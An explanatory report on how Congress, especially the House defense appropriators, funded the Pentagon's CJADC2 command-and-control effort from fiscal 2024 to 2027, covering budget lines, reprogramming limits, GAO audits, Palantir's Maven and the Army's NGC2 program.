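# The House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee and funding for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control

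## What CJADC2 is and how Congress pays for it

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Defense Department's concept for sharing battlefield data among its armed services and with allies so commanders can decide and act faster. Command and control means a commander's direction of assigned forces. "Joint" means the services work together, "all-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" means foreign partners are included. The department set out the goals in 2019 under the name JADC2 and added "Combined" in 2023, so older budget documents use the shorter name.

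The department pursues CJADC2 through many separate programs rather than under one contract, and a large share of those programs belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. This has made it hard for Congress to see what CJADC2 costs and which official is responsible for it.

### From a sensor to a weapon

At a 2021 Army exercise called Project Convergence, an Army command system built for air and missile defense passed sensor data from an F-35 fighter to an artillery system, according to a news article cited in *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress* (Sharp and Hacker, 2023). Sharp and Hacker both work at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. In combat, the sequence would be roughly that the aircraft detects a target and sends its position to a headquarters, a commander there decides whether to attack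 it and with what, and a gun crew receives the order and the coordinates. This is difficult because the services wrote separate requirements for their equipment, and contractors often used proprietary designs that do not exchange data easily.

Without such a link, people move data between systems by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, describes the usual practice as the "swivel chair" model. Analysts in an operations center receive data from several systems on several screens and retype them into yet another system, partly because the data come in different formats and at different levels of classification.

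AI can sort incoming data in this chain to pick out likely targets, and it can recommend to the commander which weapon to use. Both uses depend on connected data systems. The Pentagon told GAO that its organizations cannot use AI tools effectively while the data stay in separate systems.

Military officials report large gains. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told the auditors that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and officials there thought advanced AI might raise that to 5,000. These figures come from the users themselves and don't show how many of the targets were correct.

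CJADC2's goals have narrowed somewhat since 2019. Officials first promoted it as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that goal as unrealistic. An October 2024 Pentagon document instead lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets over time and sharing data with allies.

### The office and the committees

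The Pentagon established the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in February 2022 as its central office for data and AI. About every three months, CDAO runs one of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which military staffs test new ways of combining live data. Central Command's tenfold figure came from tools demonstrated in one of these experiments. CDAO and the Joint Staff, which supports the nation's senior military officer, co-chair the CJADC2 cross-functional team, which coordinates work across the department and may recommend how to allocate resources. However, the services run their own programs, and GAO found that they typically put those ahead of joint ones.

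Each year, the House and Senate Armed Services committees write the defense authorization bill, which approves programs and sets policy, and the Appropriations committees provide the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee listed JADC2 among the initiatives for which it authorized increased funding in fiscal 2024, but the Pentagon cannot spend authorized funds until the appropriators provide them. The authorizers' leverage is mainly over organization. In their fiscal 2024 bill, they told the Pentagon to set clear roles and responsibilities for CJADC2 and to brief Congress every quarter, Defense One (2023) reported. The House Armed Services Committee had also asked for the GAO audit.

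The House Appropriations Committee's Subcommittee on Defense (the House subcommittee) writes the first House draft of the defense spending bill. It held six hearings and seven classified sessions on the fiscal 2024 request between February and April 2023. The full committee then publishes a report with its bill, setting out amounts line by line along with criticisms and demands for information. The committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) says that members had told officials beforehand to justify their requests clearly and that, for many programs, the department had not done so. It recommends about $20 billion in program reductions across an $826 billion bill, for reasons including schedule delays and unjustified cost increases. Programs that officials cannot explain line by line are therefore easy to cut, which is a problem for CJADC2 because it is spread over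 dozens of lines.

### One line, from request to reprogramming

Congress adds, cuts and moves research money by program element, a numbered line in the budget. In fiscal 2024, which ended on September 30, 2024, CDAO's main line was number 130 in the defense-wide research account, which funds Pentagon offices and agencies outside the services. The President requested $615.2 million for that line.

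In a draft report, the House Appropriations Committee (2023) raised the line to $704.5 million. About $60 million of the increase was new money, most of it for a management pilot that would, among other things, give the defense committees online access to project data. The other $29 million came from thirteen small transfers out of other lines, the smallest of which was $213,000 from an aviation safety project. The committee wanted CDAO to develop shared digital tools that other offices had been building separately. It also warned that "unclear roles and responsibilities" put the effort at risk and asked CDAO to report on who would do what, including on JADC2.

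Working from the same request, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended moving $235.3 million of CDAO's money to a new program element for JADC2 and $172.7 million to another new one, Alpha-1, for tools that other parts of the department could use to build AI. If all of that money came from line 130, the committee would have removed two thirds of the President's request for that line.

House and Senate negotiators settle these differences in the final act. They publish the agreed amounts in a joint explanatory statement, which replaces the two committees' figures.

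The amounts can still change after the act becomes law. Moving appropriated money from one budget line to another is called reprogramming, and above a set amount the Pentagon needs the defense committees' approval first. The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2024 report sets the limit for a research line at $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. The limit is therefore $8 million for a $40 million line and $10 million for any line above $50 million. For CDAO's requested $615 million, $10 million is under 2 percent.

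The limit is cumulative. Three transfers of $4 million out of CDAO's line would total $12 million, so the third would need approval. The Senate committee proposed raising the $10 million limit to $15 million and keeping the 20 percent test. A stricter rule covers money that the committees have specifically added or cut. The Pentagon must list each of these items at the stated amount in the baseline it uses to measure later transfers.

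These limits apply to money that enters or leaves a line. Officials can move money within a line much more freely, except for items that Congress has singled out. The Senate committee's proposal therefore mattered in practice. CDAO could shift $20 million between JADC2 and Alpha-1 during the year without asking if both were in the same line, but would need the committees' consent if each had its own program element.

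### Why CJADC2 has no single price

In March 2023 the Pentagon said its fiscal 2024 request included $1.4 billion for JADC2, apparently the first time it had given a total for its annual spending on the effort. Kathleen Miller, a senior official in the Pentagon comptroller's office, later broke the figure into five parts, according to Carberry's *Congress Seeks Clarity on JADC2 Spending*. CDAO accounted for $615 million, which paid for a data layer, mission command applications and the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) accounted for $500 million, the Navy's Project Overmatch for $192 million and the Army's Project Convergence for $66 million. The remaining $28 million went to the Joint Staff to support the cross-functional team.

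Miller acknowledged that the count omitted some $385 million of work on AI and machine learning, which would benefit JADC2 but had broader purposes, and much of the hardware that JADC2 would connect, such as sensors, radars and communications systems. Including the AI work would bring the total to about $1.8 billion. There is good reason to leave out the hardware, because a total that included every connected aircraft and gun would show little about the cost of connecting them. The F-35 was the sensor in the Army's exercise, for example, and the House committee recommended $9.6 billion for F-35s in fiscal 2024 alone.

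Sharp and Hacker had meanwhile built an outside estimate. They searched the budget documents for terms such as JADC2, ABMS and Overmatch, and kept the initiatives they judged probably would not exist in their present form without JADC2. They counted 23 initiatives, with requests totaling about $1.4 billion. They were unsure whether two Space Force lines qualified, and including both raises the estimate to $3.5 billion.

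Nearly all of that difference comes from one of the two, a $2.1 billion line called Space Technology Development and Prototyping. In fiscal 2022 the Space Development Agency held the money for it. The agency is building a "transport layer" of hundreds of low-orbit satellites to carry command and control data around the world. A person who counts the network that moves the data will include the satellites, but one who counts only work done specifically for JADC2 may well not.

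Sharp and Hacker had circulated earlier versions before the Pentagon's figure came out, and they took the match between that figure and their lower figure as support for their method. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two lists contain different items.

| Fiscal 2024 request, $ million (rounded) | Pentagon count | CSBA lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | 615 | none |
| Air Force, ABMS line | 500 | 501 |
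| Navy | 192 | 206 |
| Army | 66 | 127 |
| Joint Staff | 28 | 29 |
| Other defense-wide lines | none | 311 |
| Other Air Force and Space Force lines | none | 196 |
| Total | 1,401 | 1,369 |

The lists have at most about $790 million in common. CSBA's appendix has no line for CDAO, the largest item in the Pentagon's count. It instead includes items that Miller did not mention, the largest of which is $179 million for 5G communications technology. Adding CDAO's request to the CSBA estimate would give a range of roughly $2.0 billion to $4.1 billion.

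The CDAO figure may be too high. Miller's $615 million equals the whole of line 130, so she appears to have counted everything on it as JADC2. The Senate Appropriations Committee identified only $235 million of CDAO's money in the same request as JADC2 funding. Using the committee's figure would lower the Pentagon's own total to about $1.0 billion.

Each of these totals follows from a defensible choice about what to include, and the Pentagon had no settled definition that would rule any of them out. In April 2025, GAO found that the department still struggled to explain what counts as a CJADC2 investment. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function, could not tell the auditors how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO recommended a framework to guide spending and track progress. The department partly agreed, saying that a review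 process it was already developing would give the Secretary of Defense the necessary information.

Miller defended scattered funding, saying the money belonged in many parts of the research budget because the services were still experimenting and adjusting. Sharp and Hacker also warned against too much central control, because the services may turn against the whole effort if senior officials choose which projects to back before the experiments have produced results. They acknowledged the counterargument that some of these efforts are old programs under new names and no longer warrant the leeway given to early research.

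Their case for leaving the projects with the services is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the list of projects from the public. When they wrote in April 2023, the department had never released a full list, though it reportedly tracked the projects internally.

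## The fiscal 2024 bill and the consolidation of funding

In the summer of 2023, both appropriations committees worried that responsibility for the Pentagon's digital and command-and-control work was unclear, but proposed different remedies. The House committee added money to CDAO's existing budget line and told officials to explain how they would divide the work. The Senate committee wanted a separate line for JADC2 and one official responsible for it. Congress passed the final act in March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year, and it reportedly followed the Senate's structure.

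### The House adds to CDAO's budget

The House Appropriations Committee discussed JADC2 in the "Digital Transformation" passage of its June 2023 report. Members praised the Pentagon for creating CDAO and required the report on roles and responsibilities within 120 days of the bill's enactment. CDAO was to write it with six other offices, including those that oversee weapons buying, research, testing and the budget.

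JADC2 was one of six subjects for that report. The others included digital business practices, checks for foreign influence on companies and universities that seek Pentagon money, and ways to release funds faster.

The thirteen transfers into CDAO's main line also leaned toward office systems. In its draft report, the House Appropriations Committee took $5 million from operational testing, $4 million from an information technology line and $3.9 million from the system that tracks military readiness. It also took $2 million from a modeling project that it said had no acquisition strategy. It labeled most of the transfers digital "alignment" and none JADC2. The transfer closest to battlefield data sharing was $1.1 million from the Joint Tactical Information Distribution System, a military radio data link.

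The committee cut just one CDAO line, a small management account. It reduced that line from $17.2 million to $13.4 million for "excess growth".

The House committee also recommended about $1 billion for a "hedge portfolio" of cheap drones, satellites, communications nodes and AI software that the military could field within one to three years, and it listed JADC2 among the problems these systems might help solve. The money would have gone to the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The House bill would therefore have left work relevant to JADC2 under at least two defense-wide offices.

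Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, gave a larger CDAO figure when the bill reached the floor in September 2023. He said the bill provided $751 million for the office "to further accelerate business modernization", according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2024* (2023). Calvert gave no breakdown, but the amount is close to the $752.3 million total for CDAO's three research lines in the draft report, which included $704.5 million for the main line, $34.4 million for military intelligence work and $13.4 million for the management account.

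His figure probably came from that sum. The President had already requested $666.8 million for the same three lines, so the committee was adding about $85 million, of which $29 million came from other offices' budgets. Calvert was also talking about making the civilian workforce more efficient, and he did not mention JADC2. His $751 million is therefore a total for CDAO and does not show how much the House wanted to spend on JADC2.

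### The Senate proposes a separate line

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 27 votes to 1 on July 27, 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In a section of its report devoted to JADC2, the committee called the funding for defense-wide JADC2 work "diffuse" and said this made it hard to identify which activities belonged to the effort and which officials were responsible for its goals. It recommended putting all of that money into one program element.

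The new line would also include funding for the Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting data. ("Fires" are attacks with weapons such as artillery and missiles.) The head of US Indo-Pacific Command had called the network a high priority. The committee understood that the network was being developed separately from the work of the JADC2 cross-functional team, although both were meant to improve joint command and control. Pentagon officials had sometimes explained the split by saying that the network was a near-term solution and the team was working on lasting ones.

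The committee didn't object to having both, but it wanted them to reinforce each other, and it said the same of the three service efforts, Project Overmatch, Project Convergence and ABMS. If the first two run separately, Indo-Pacific Command could get a quick system that later has to be rebuilt or replaced because it doesn't fit the permanent design. Inside Defense, a trade news service, described the proposed merger as an attempt to synchronize the two efforts.

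The committee recommended $454.3 million for the combined line. It took $235.3 million of that from CDAO's request, $30 million from a rapid prototyping line and $9.1 million from a Joint Staff line for making command systems work together. The remaining amount, about $180 million, came from other transfers or new money. Some of that may be for the Joint Fires Network, since the committee meant to move all of the network's money into the line.

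Alpha-1, the second new line, was for AI. The committee reasoned that the services, combatant commands and agencies would each have to put AI to use themselves, but that CDAO could supply them with common tools for building it. The line combined $172.7 million from CDAO's request with $50 million that the committee added for a shared platform for autonomous systems. Within 60 days of enactment, CDAO was to list its goals with each participating organization and what each was spending. The committee said it wanted CDAO's spending to be more transparent, and encouraged the Pentagon to present AI spending better in the next year's request.

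The table compares the request with the two committees' recommendations. The House figures come from the draft report.

| Defense-wide research line, $ million | Request | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO, main line | 615.2 | 704.5 | 246.0 |
| JADC2, including the Joint Fires Network | no line | no line | 454.3 |
| Alpha-1 | no line | no line | 222.7 |
| CDAO, military intelligence | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
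| CDAO, management account | 17.2 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
| Joint Staff, command system integration | 28.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| Rapid prototyping | 110.3 | 110.3 | 47.0 |

The Senate committee was both reorganizing this work and increasing its budget. The Senate version cuts CDAO's main line by $369 million, but that line and the two new ones total $923 million, one and a half times the request for the main line alone.

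### What the appropriators objected to

People often summarize the fiscal 2024 bill by saying that appropriators complained about unclear requirements for JADC2. In Pentagon usage, requirements describe what a system must be able to do. An acquisition strategy covers how the department will buy the system and who will manage the purchase, and a resourcing strategy covers how much money it will need and when.

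The Senate committee commended the Pentagon for progress in defining requirements but said it had not put enough emphasis on "the acquisition and resourcing strategy". It asked the Secretary of Defense to name, within 90 days of enactment, a single acquisition executive responsible for developing and implementing JADC2. The secretary was also to set out a funding strategy across the Pentagon's five-year spending plan and a framework for choosing between near-term and long-term work. After that, the committee wanted a briefing twice a year.

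The House committee's complaint was about roles and responsibilities. Its general introduction does criticize the department for failing to justify many requests, and Calvert told the House that the Pentagon would get no "blank checks", listing poor justification and unjustified cost growth among the reasons for refusing money. But CDAO did well by those standards. The committee increased the office's main line by 15 percent and cut only $3.8 million from its management account, because of growth rather than poor requirements.

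The summary is partly right. If the Pentagon had fully settled what it needed from JADC2, the Senate committee would have had less reason to ask how officials would choose between near-term and long-term capabilities. But both committees wanted to know who was in charge, and the Senate committee also wanted a plan for paying for the work. A clearer list of functions would not have met either committee's objection, and neither committee proposed withholding JADC2 money until the requirements improved.

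### The final act and the $343 million

House and Senate negotiators released their compromise in March 2024. The defense portion totaled $814.4 billion, 0.2 percent below the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 Defense Appropriations* (2024). The act reportedly provided $343 million for JADC2 in a consolidated line under CDAO.

The Senate's approach to structuring the funding appears to have prevailed, since the House committee had proposed no JADC2 line. However, the $343 million is about a quarter less than the $454.3 million that the Senate committee recommended.

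The negotiators also adopted the Senate committee's higher reprogramming limit of $15 million for research lines, according to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (2024). That is about 4 percent of a $343 million line.

In the same statement, the negotiators gave the House and Senate committee reports the same weight as their own text, except where they specifically decided otherwise. So by default, the Pentagon had to give Congress both the Senate's JADC2 plan and the House's account of roles and responsibilities. The act became law on March 23, 2024, so the Senate's plan was due in late June and the House's report a month later. This order made sense, because the department would have to name a responsible executive before CDAO explained how everyone else would work together.

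This left little time for either document to affect the year it was written for. The plan would arrive about three months before the fiscal year ended, and the Pentagon had already sent Congress its request for fiscal 2025. Until the act passed, continuing resolutions had funded the government. These stopgap laws keep funding largely at the previous year's levels and generally rule out new programs.

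The House had more success with the Defense Innovation Unit. The negotiators added $841.8 million to the unit's accounts but replaced the House committee's text on the hedge portfolio with their own. They also replaced the passage about the management pilot for which the House had wanted to give CDAO $50 million.

The $343 million covers only defense-wide money, which is all the Senate committee proposed to consolidate. The $1.4 billion that the Pentagon had requested for JADC2 also included Air Force, Navy and Army projects, which Congress funds through the services' own accounts. Those projects made up $758 million, more than half of the request. The difference between the two totals therefore does not represent a cut of three quarters.

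That leaves about $643 million of the Pentagon's count in defense-wide accounts. The $300 million difference between that and $343 million isn't a cut either, because the Pentagon had counted all of CDAO's main line as JADC2, while the Senate committee assigned part of that money to Alpha-1 and left another part where it was. CDAO could still spend the money, but under a different heading.

The new line could also include money that the Pentagon had left out of its $1.4 billion total. The Senate committee's version, for example, drew on the rapid prototyping line, but none of the five items in the Pentagon's total was for rapid prototyping. A fair test of whether JADC2 funding was cut would require adding up the final amounts for the service projects and for every line that JADC2 money was moved from or to. The best starting point is the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming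 Actions*, which lists the requested amount and the amount after congressional action side by side.

### The case against consolidation

Sharp and Hacker had warned in April 2023, before either committee published its report, that the services might turn against JADC2 if senior officials picked winners too early. A service can do a lot of damage without openly refusing to cooperate, for instance by assigning few staff to joint work or delaying changes to its own systems to fit a common standard.

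The Senate committee's funding proposal mostly avoided this problem. It moved no money out of ABMS, Project Overmatch or Project Convergence, so the services would have kept control of their own experiments. Alpha-1 was a similar compromise in which CDAO provided common tools and the organizations that needed them decided how to use them. In the final explanatory statement, the negotiators also favored delegating decisions about new capabilities to the officials who handle requirements, acquisition and budgets, partly because those officials were connected to users in the services.

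The argument is stronger against the single acquisition executive. The committee wanted this person to be accountable for all of JADC2's development and implementation, but most of the spending would stay with the services. An executive with authority over service budgets could stop a service's project early, which is the outcome Sharp and Hacker feared, but an executive without it would answer for work that other people controlled. The committee asked the Pentagon to name the executive but did not say how much authority the job should carry.

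Merging the Joint Fires Network into the JADC2 line would let officials take $20 million from the network during the year if the long-term work ran short of money. They would not have to ask Congress unless the committees had specifically protected that amount. Although consolidation would make the total cost of the defense-wide effort easier to see, it would also make it less certain that Indo-Pacific Command got the system it had asked for.

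Congress could have required a complete annual list of JADC2 projects and left the money where it was. That would have disrupted the experiments less and answered the complaint that nobody could trace the spending, but it would not have put anyone in charge. The Senate committee had the better case for a single budget line for the defense-wide money, because several offices were spending it on closely related work. The case for extending that control to the services' projects was much weaker, and the committee didn't try to make it.

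## Defense-wide funding from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2027

The combined JADC2 line stayed in the hundreds of millions of dollars for three years, but the Pentagon asked for $2.1 billion for fiscal 2027. Most of that would pay for the Maven Smart System, which is AI-enabled targeting and command software from the data company Palantir.

The table shows funding for CDAO's three largest research lines. The figures come from two Pentagon budget books, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and, after the department was renamed, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The "actual" amounts reflect changes made after Congress acted and are what the Pentagon had available to commit, not what it paid out.

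| Defense-wide research line, $ million (rounded) | JADC2 | CDAO, main line | Alpha-1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 actual | 359.1 | 340.9 | 52.9 | 752.8 |
| 2025 enacted | 301.3 | 383.0 | 53.3 | 737.6 |
| 2025 actual | 413.2 | 330.3 | 48.5 | 792.0 |
| 2026 request, regular bill | 297.8 | 9.2 | 441.8 | 748.8 |
| 2026 enacted, regular bill | 293.6 | 9.1 | 395.9 | 698.5 |
| 2026 total, with reconciliation money | 568.6 | 14.1 | 645.9 | 1,228.5 |
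| 2027 request, with reconciliation money | 2,109.9 | 11.2 | 1,469.8 | 3,590.9 |

Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget law by simple majority. Congress used it in July 2025 to give the Pentagon money outside the regular defense bill.

### Where the lines changed

CDAO's main line fell from $383.0 million to $9.2 million in the fiscal 2026 request, while Alpha-1, the line for shared AI tools, rose from $53.3 million to $441.8 million. Officials gave no reason in the budget book, but the total for the three lines barely changed, so they had probably moved most of the main line's work to Alpha-1. The increase in Alpha-1 is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon wanted to spend eight times as much on AI tools.

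Two smaller CDAO lines, one for military intelligence and one for management, list no funding for fiscal 2026 or 2027. The budget books don't show where that work went, if it continued.

The Pentagon also reversed part of the Senate's consolidation. The Senate committee had wanted all of the Joint Fires Network's money in the JADC2 line, but the Pentagon gave the network two lines of its own in the fiscal 2026 request, with $10 million from the regular bill and $24 million from reconciliation. The network received the $10 million and about $10 million of the reconciliation money, and the Pentagon requested $35 million for fiscal 2027.

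The two efforts still shared technology. The network's fiscal 2026 plans included a first operations center at Indo-Pacific Command and links to four other combatant commands that would use CDAO's data-sharing work, according to budget material republished on HigherGov, a commercial database. But the Pentagon could no longer shift money freely between the network and CDAO's longer-term work, which removed one risk of combining them.

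### Fiscal 2025 and the continuing resolution

The Pentagon requested $222.9 million for the JADC2 line in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*. That was about a third less than the $343 million reported for fiscal 2024. Officials projected $232.7 million for fiscal 2026 and $199.9 million for fiscal 2027.

In *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it had fully funded the request for CDAO's activities, including Alpha-1 and CJADC2. It also urged the Secretary of Defense to give the office more resources and asked the department to use AI more in administration and business systems.

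The committee's concern about CJADC2 had become more technical. Members thought that "significant gaps" revealed by the services' own projects could impair both the Joint Fires Network and CJADC2's wider goals. The committee wanted a central catalog of data interfaces, the agreed methods by which one program requests data from another. It wanted any supplier to be able to register an interface, and any user to be able to connect to it, without help from the company that built or maintained the catalog.

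Suppose one company makes a radar and another writes targeting software. The software company could use such a catalog to find the radar's interface and connect to its data directly. Without the catalog, both companies might have to wait for a third to build the connection, and that company could charge for the work or favor its own products.

The committee told the Pentagon to present a plan within 60 days of the bill's enactment. The plan had to cover the next two five-year spending plans, explain which interfaces would come first, and address data at every level of classification.

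That bill never became law. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution in March 2025 for the rest of the fiscal year. The 60-day deadline never took effect, and no joint explanatory statement gave the committee's instructions the weight they had carried in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon could still brief members voluntarily, but it was not formally required to.

The resolution provided $301.3 million for JADC2, which was $78 million above the request but $42 million below the $343 million reported for fiscal 2024. Congress did not issue an explanatory statement, so it published no line-by-line reasons for such differences.

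The amount then rose again, to $413.2 million for fiscal 2025 in the Pentagon's later figures, $112 million more than the enacted amount. Officials split the line between two budget categories, with $271.6 million under management support and $141.6 million under system development, so a reader who finds only the larger entry would wrongly conclude that the line had shrunk.

The budget books do not show where the additional $112 million came from. CDAO's main line ended the year $53 million below its enacted level, which could account for some of it. If officials reprogrammed the money, they would have needed the committees' approval, because the increase exceeded the $15 million limit that Congress adopted for fiscal 2024.

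### What the auditors found

GAO published its review of CJADC2 in April 2025, a few weeks after the continuing resolution passed. The auditors examined policies, plans and briefings on the department's goals, and documents on the services' projects. They also interviewed officials from the services, all 11 combatant commands and the CJADC2 cross-functional team. This gave them good evidence of how the effort was managed, but this kind of review cannot show how well the software would work in a war.

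GAO found that six years into the effort, the department had no framework to guide CJADC2 investments or track progress toward its goals. The services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation. GAO warned that, as a result, the department would get the capability much more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

Such a framework would let officials compare projects before paying for them. If the Army and Navy each asked for money to share target data, for example, the department could check whether both projects served the same goal and whether one system could do both jobs. It would also help appropriators, because a budget line shows how much money an office received but not how much progress it made toward a working CJADC2.

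GAO made three recommendations:

- The department should establish a framework that guides command-and-control investments and measures progress.
- It should collect and share lessons from experiments and real operations. Few people outside an experiment knew what it had taught, so other organizations risked repeating the work.
- It should identify, assess and address the main obstacles to CJADC2.

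The Pentagon agreed with two of the recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026, meaning it had not confirmed enough action to close them. The department may have done some work that GAO had yet to check.

Overly restrictive classification was one of the main obstacles. If an analyst classifies a target's location too highly, an allied crew that could attack the target may not be allowed to see the location. Officials told GAO that they knew of no organization working on a solution, and CJADC2's leaders said such problems were outside their responsibilities.

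That answer is a good reason to doubt that CDAO can manage CJADC2 as a whole. The office can buy software and run experiments, but the services control most of their own projects, and CDAO cannot change the classification rules on its own. The House committee had viewed CDAO more favorably in 2024, when it asked for more resources for the office. More money would help with software and staff but would not give CDAO authority over other organizations. Moving CJADC2 to a different office would solve this only if the new manager had that authority.

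In July 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found a similar problem in the part of CJADC2 that involves allies. It reported progress on sharing information with partners through security that protects the data itself, rather than only the network that carries it, but found that the Air Force was developing the connections between US commands and partner networks without clearly defined standards for a minimum viable release or for full capability. The department also lacked a standard framework for assessing its information work.

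Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, had said that CJADC2 reached "minimum viable capability" in February 2024, according to GovConWire's *3 Progress Areas as DOD’s CJADC2 Enters 2025*. She may have been right about the tools available at the time, but the inspector general's finding means that the Pentagon had no clear standard for judging when a first version was ready, at least for the connections with allies.

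### Fiscal 2026 and the reconciliation money

The Pentagon requested $297.8 million for JADC2 in fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* is dated June 16, 2025, and the Pentagon's line-by-line research request is from the same month, so House members had little time to question individual amounts before finishing their draft.

Congress eventually provided $293.6 million in the regular bill, 1.4 percent less than the request. It cut Alpha-1 more heavily, from $441.8 million to $395.9 million. The January 2026 joint explanatory statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee posted, kept the $15 million reprogramming limit for research lines.

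The reconciliation law had a much larger effect. The Pentagon's plan for the reconciliation money added $275 million for JADC2, nearly doubling the line, although the June 2025 request had sought none for it. Alpha-1 got $250 million, compared with the $140.7 million requested.

The reconciliation law weakened the House subcommittee's control over CJADC2 spending because the Armed Services committees wrote the defense part of it. The appropriators had slightly cut the JADC2 line in their own bill, but the line still ended up with almost twice what the Pentagon had originally requested.

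### How CDAO used the line

The JADC2 line pays for several kinds of work that depend on one another. HigherGov's copy of the fiscal 2025 budget material describes a data integration layer that takes in data from different systems, converts it to usable formats and sends it where it is needed. Staff officers use mission command applications to view that data and act on it. CDAO tests the layer and the applications in the Global Information Dominance Experiments.

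According to the budget request, CDAO also planned to put software on classified networks used by the US Pacific Fleet, develop applications for urgent targets and supply a common data layer for the Joint Fires Network.

The applications have since become the main expense. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on them in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for them, almost the whole JADC2 budget line. That leaves at most about $110 million for everything else, although the applications budget also covers some work to bring in new data sources.

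Maven is the largest of these applications. Officials describe it as cloud software that combines thousands of data streams for AI-assisted work. The fiscal 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to it across the joint force and the services. Another $60 million would pay for a virtual operations center that troops with poor connections could open in a web browser.

The Pentagon signed its first Maven contract with Palantir in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million over five years. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling limits how much the Pentagon can order but does not commit it to spend that amount. The Maven request for fiscal 2027 alone exceeds the ceiling for the entire contract, so the Pentagon would probably need to raise it again or sign another agreement.

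In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established program with a place in the department's long-term plans. Officials gave this change as the reason for the larger request. They said the money would turn "fragmented deployments" into a system the whole department could use and would "create clear lines of accountability for performance and management".

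The Pentagon also planned to request more than $1.9 billion a year for the applications from fiscal 2028 through 2031. Together with the fiscal 2027 request, that comes to at least $9.6 billion over five years. Two years earlier, officials had projected $199.9 million for the entire JADC2 line in fiscal 2027, less than a tenth of what they eventually requested.

There is a reasonable case for buying one system for everyone. Commands that use the same software can see the same data and spend less time retyping it. A formal program with a five-year budget also partly meets the Senate committee's 2023 demand for a long-term funding strategy. Congress can probably question one large program more easily than many small deployments.

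The main risk is dependence on one company, Palantir. The request would fund other companies to develop applications, but they would build and run them on Maven. In 2024, the House committee wanted suppliers and users to be able to share data without help from whoever built the central catalog. Maven could meet that standard if the government controls the interfaces and the rights to its data. If Palantir controls them, competitors would depend on it for access, and the Pentagon would be in a weak position to negotiate license renewals.

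More licenses would not fix the classification problem GAO described, either. Two headquarters could both have Maven and still be unable to share a target's location because one lacks permission to see it.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress had little public information to help it judge such a large increase. DefenseScoop reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the two initiatives behind the Maven and virtual operations center requests, and a spokesperson declined to explain them further. Officials may have told the committees more in private.

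The reprogramming rules do not cover most transfers within a line, so a line this large also weakens them. Officials could move $50 million from the virtual operations center to Maven licenses without asking Congress, unless appropriators protected the center's money separately. The consolidated line was supposed to make CJADC2 spending easier to follow, but it has become too broad for that. Separate amounts for Maven, the data layer and the experiments would give Congress more control while keeping CDAO in charge of all three.

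The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill by 34 votes to 27 on June 24, 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9495, then went to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*. Betty McCollum, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that the overall level of defense spending came at the expense of education, workforce training and diplomacy.

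The Pentagon's AI request relied on another reconciliation law for $500 million of Alpha-1's $1.47 billion. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in June that it was "safe to conclude" there would not be one, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *House Appropriators Release $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). All $2.1 billion of the JADC2 request, however, was in the regular budget, so the decision on Maven's expansion was up to the appropriators.

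## The Army's Next Generation Command and Control and the other service programs

The services fund their own contributions to CJADC2, and the Army's has become much larger than the central effort. For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $3.3 billion for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). That was 11 times the Pentagon's regular request for the JADC2 line. Most of the money was for radios, satellite links and computers.

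### What the Army is building

Army artillery, intelligence and other specialists have long used separate command systems that do not share data easily. NGC2 would give them applications that draw on the same data and would also replace or upgrade radios and vehicle computers. The Army divides the work into four layers, and GAO added up the amounts requested for them.

| Layer | Purpose | Fiscal 2026 request, $ million |
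|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | 1,742 |
| Infrastructure | Supplies computing and storage, with or without a cloud connection | 1,211 |
| Data | Gives every application a common source of data | 140 |
| Applications | Gives commanders and staff their tools, including a shared map | 215 |
| Total | | 3,308 |

Suppose a scout reports an enemy tank. A radio carries the report to a command vehicle, where a computer stores it. The data layer puts the report into a form that any application can use, so it appears on both the intelligence officer's map and the artillery officer's list of targets without anyone retyping it.

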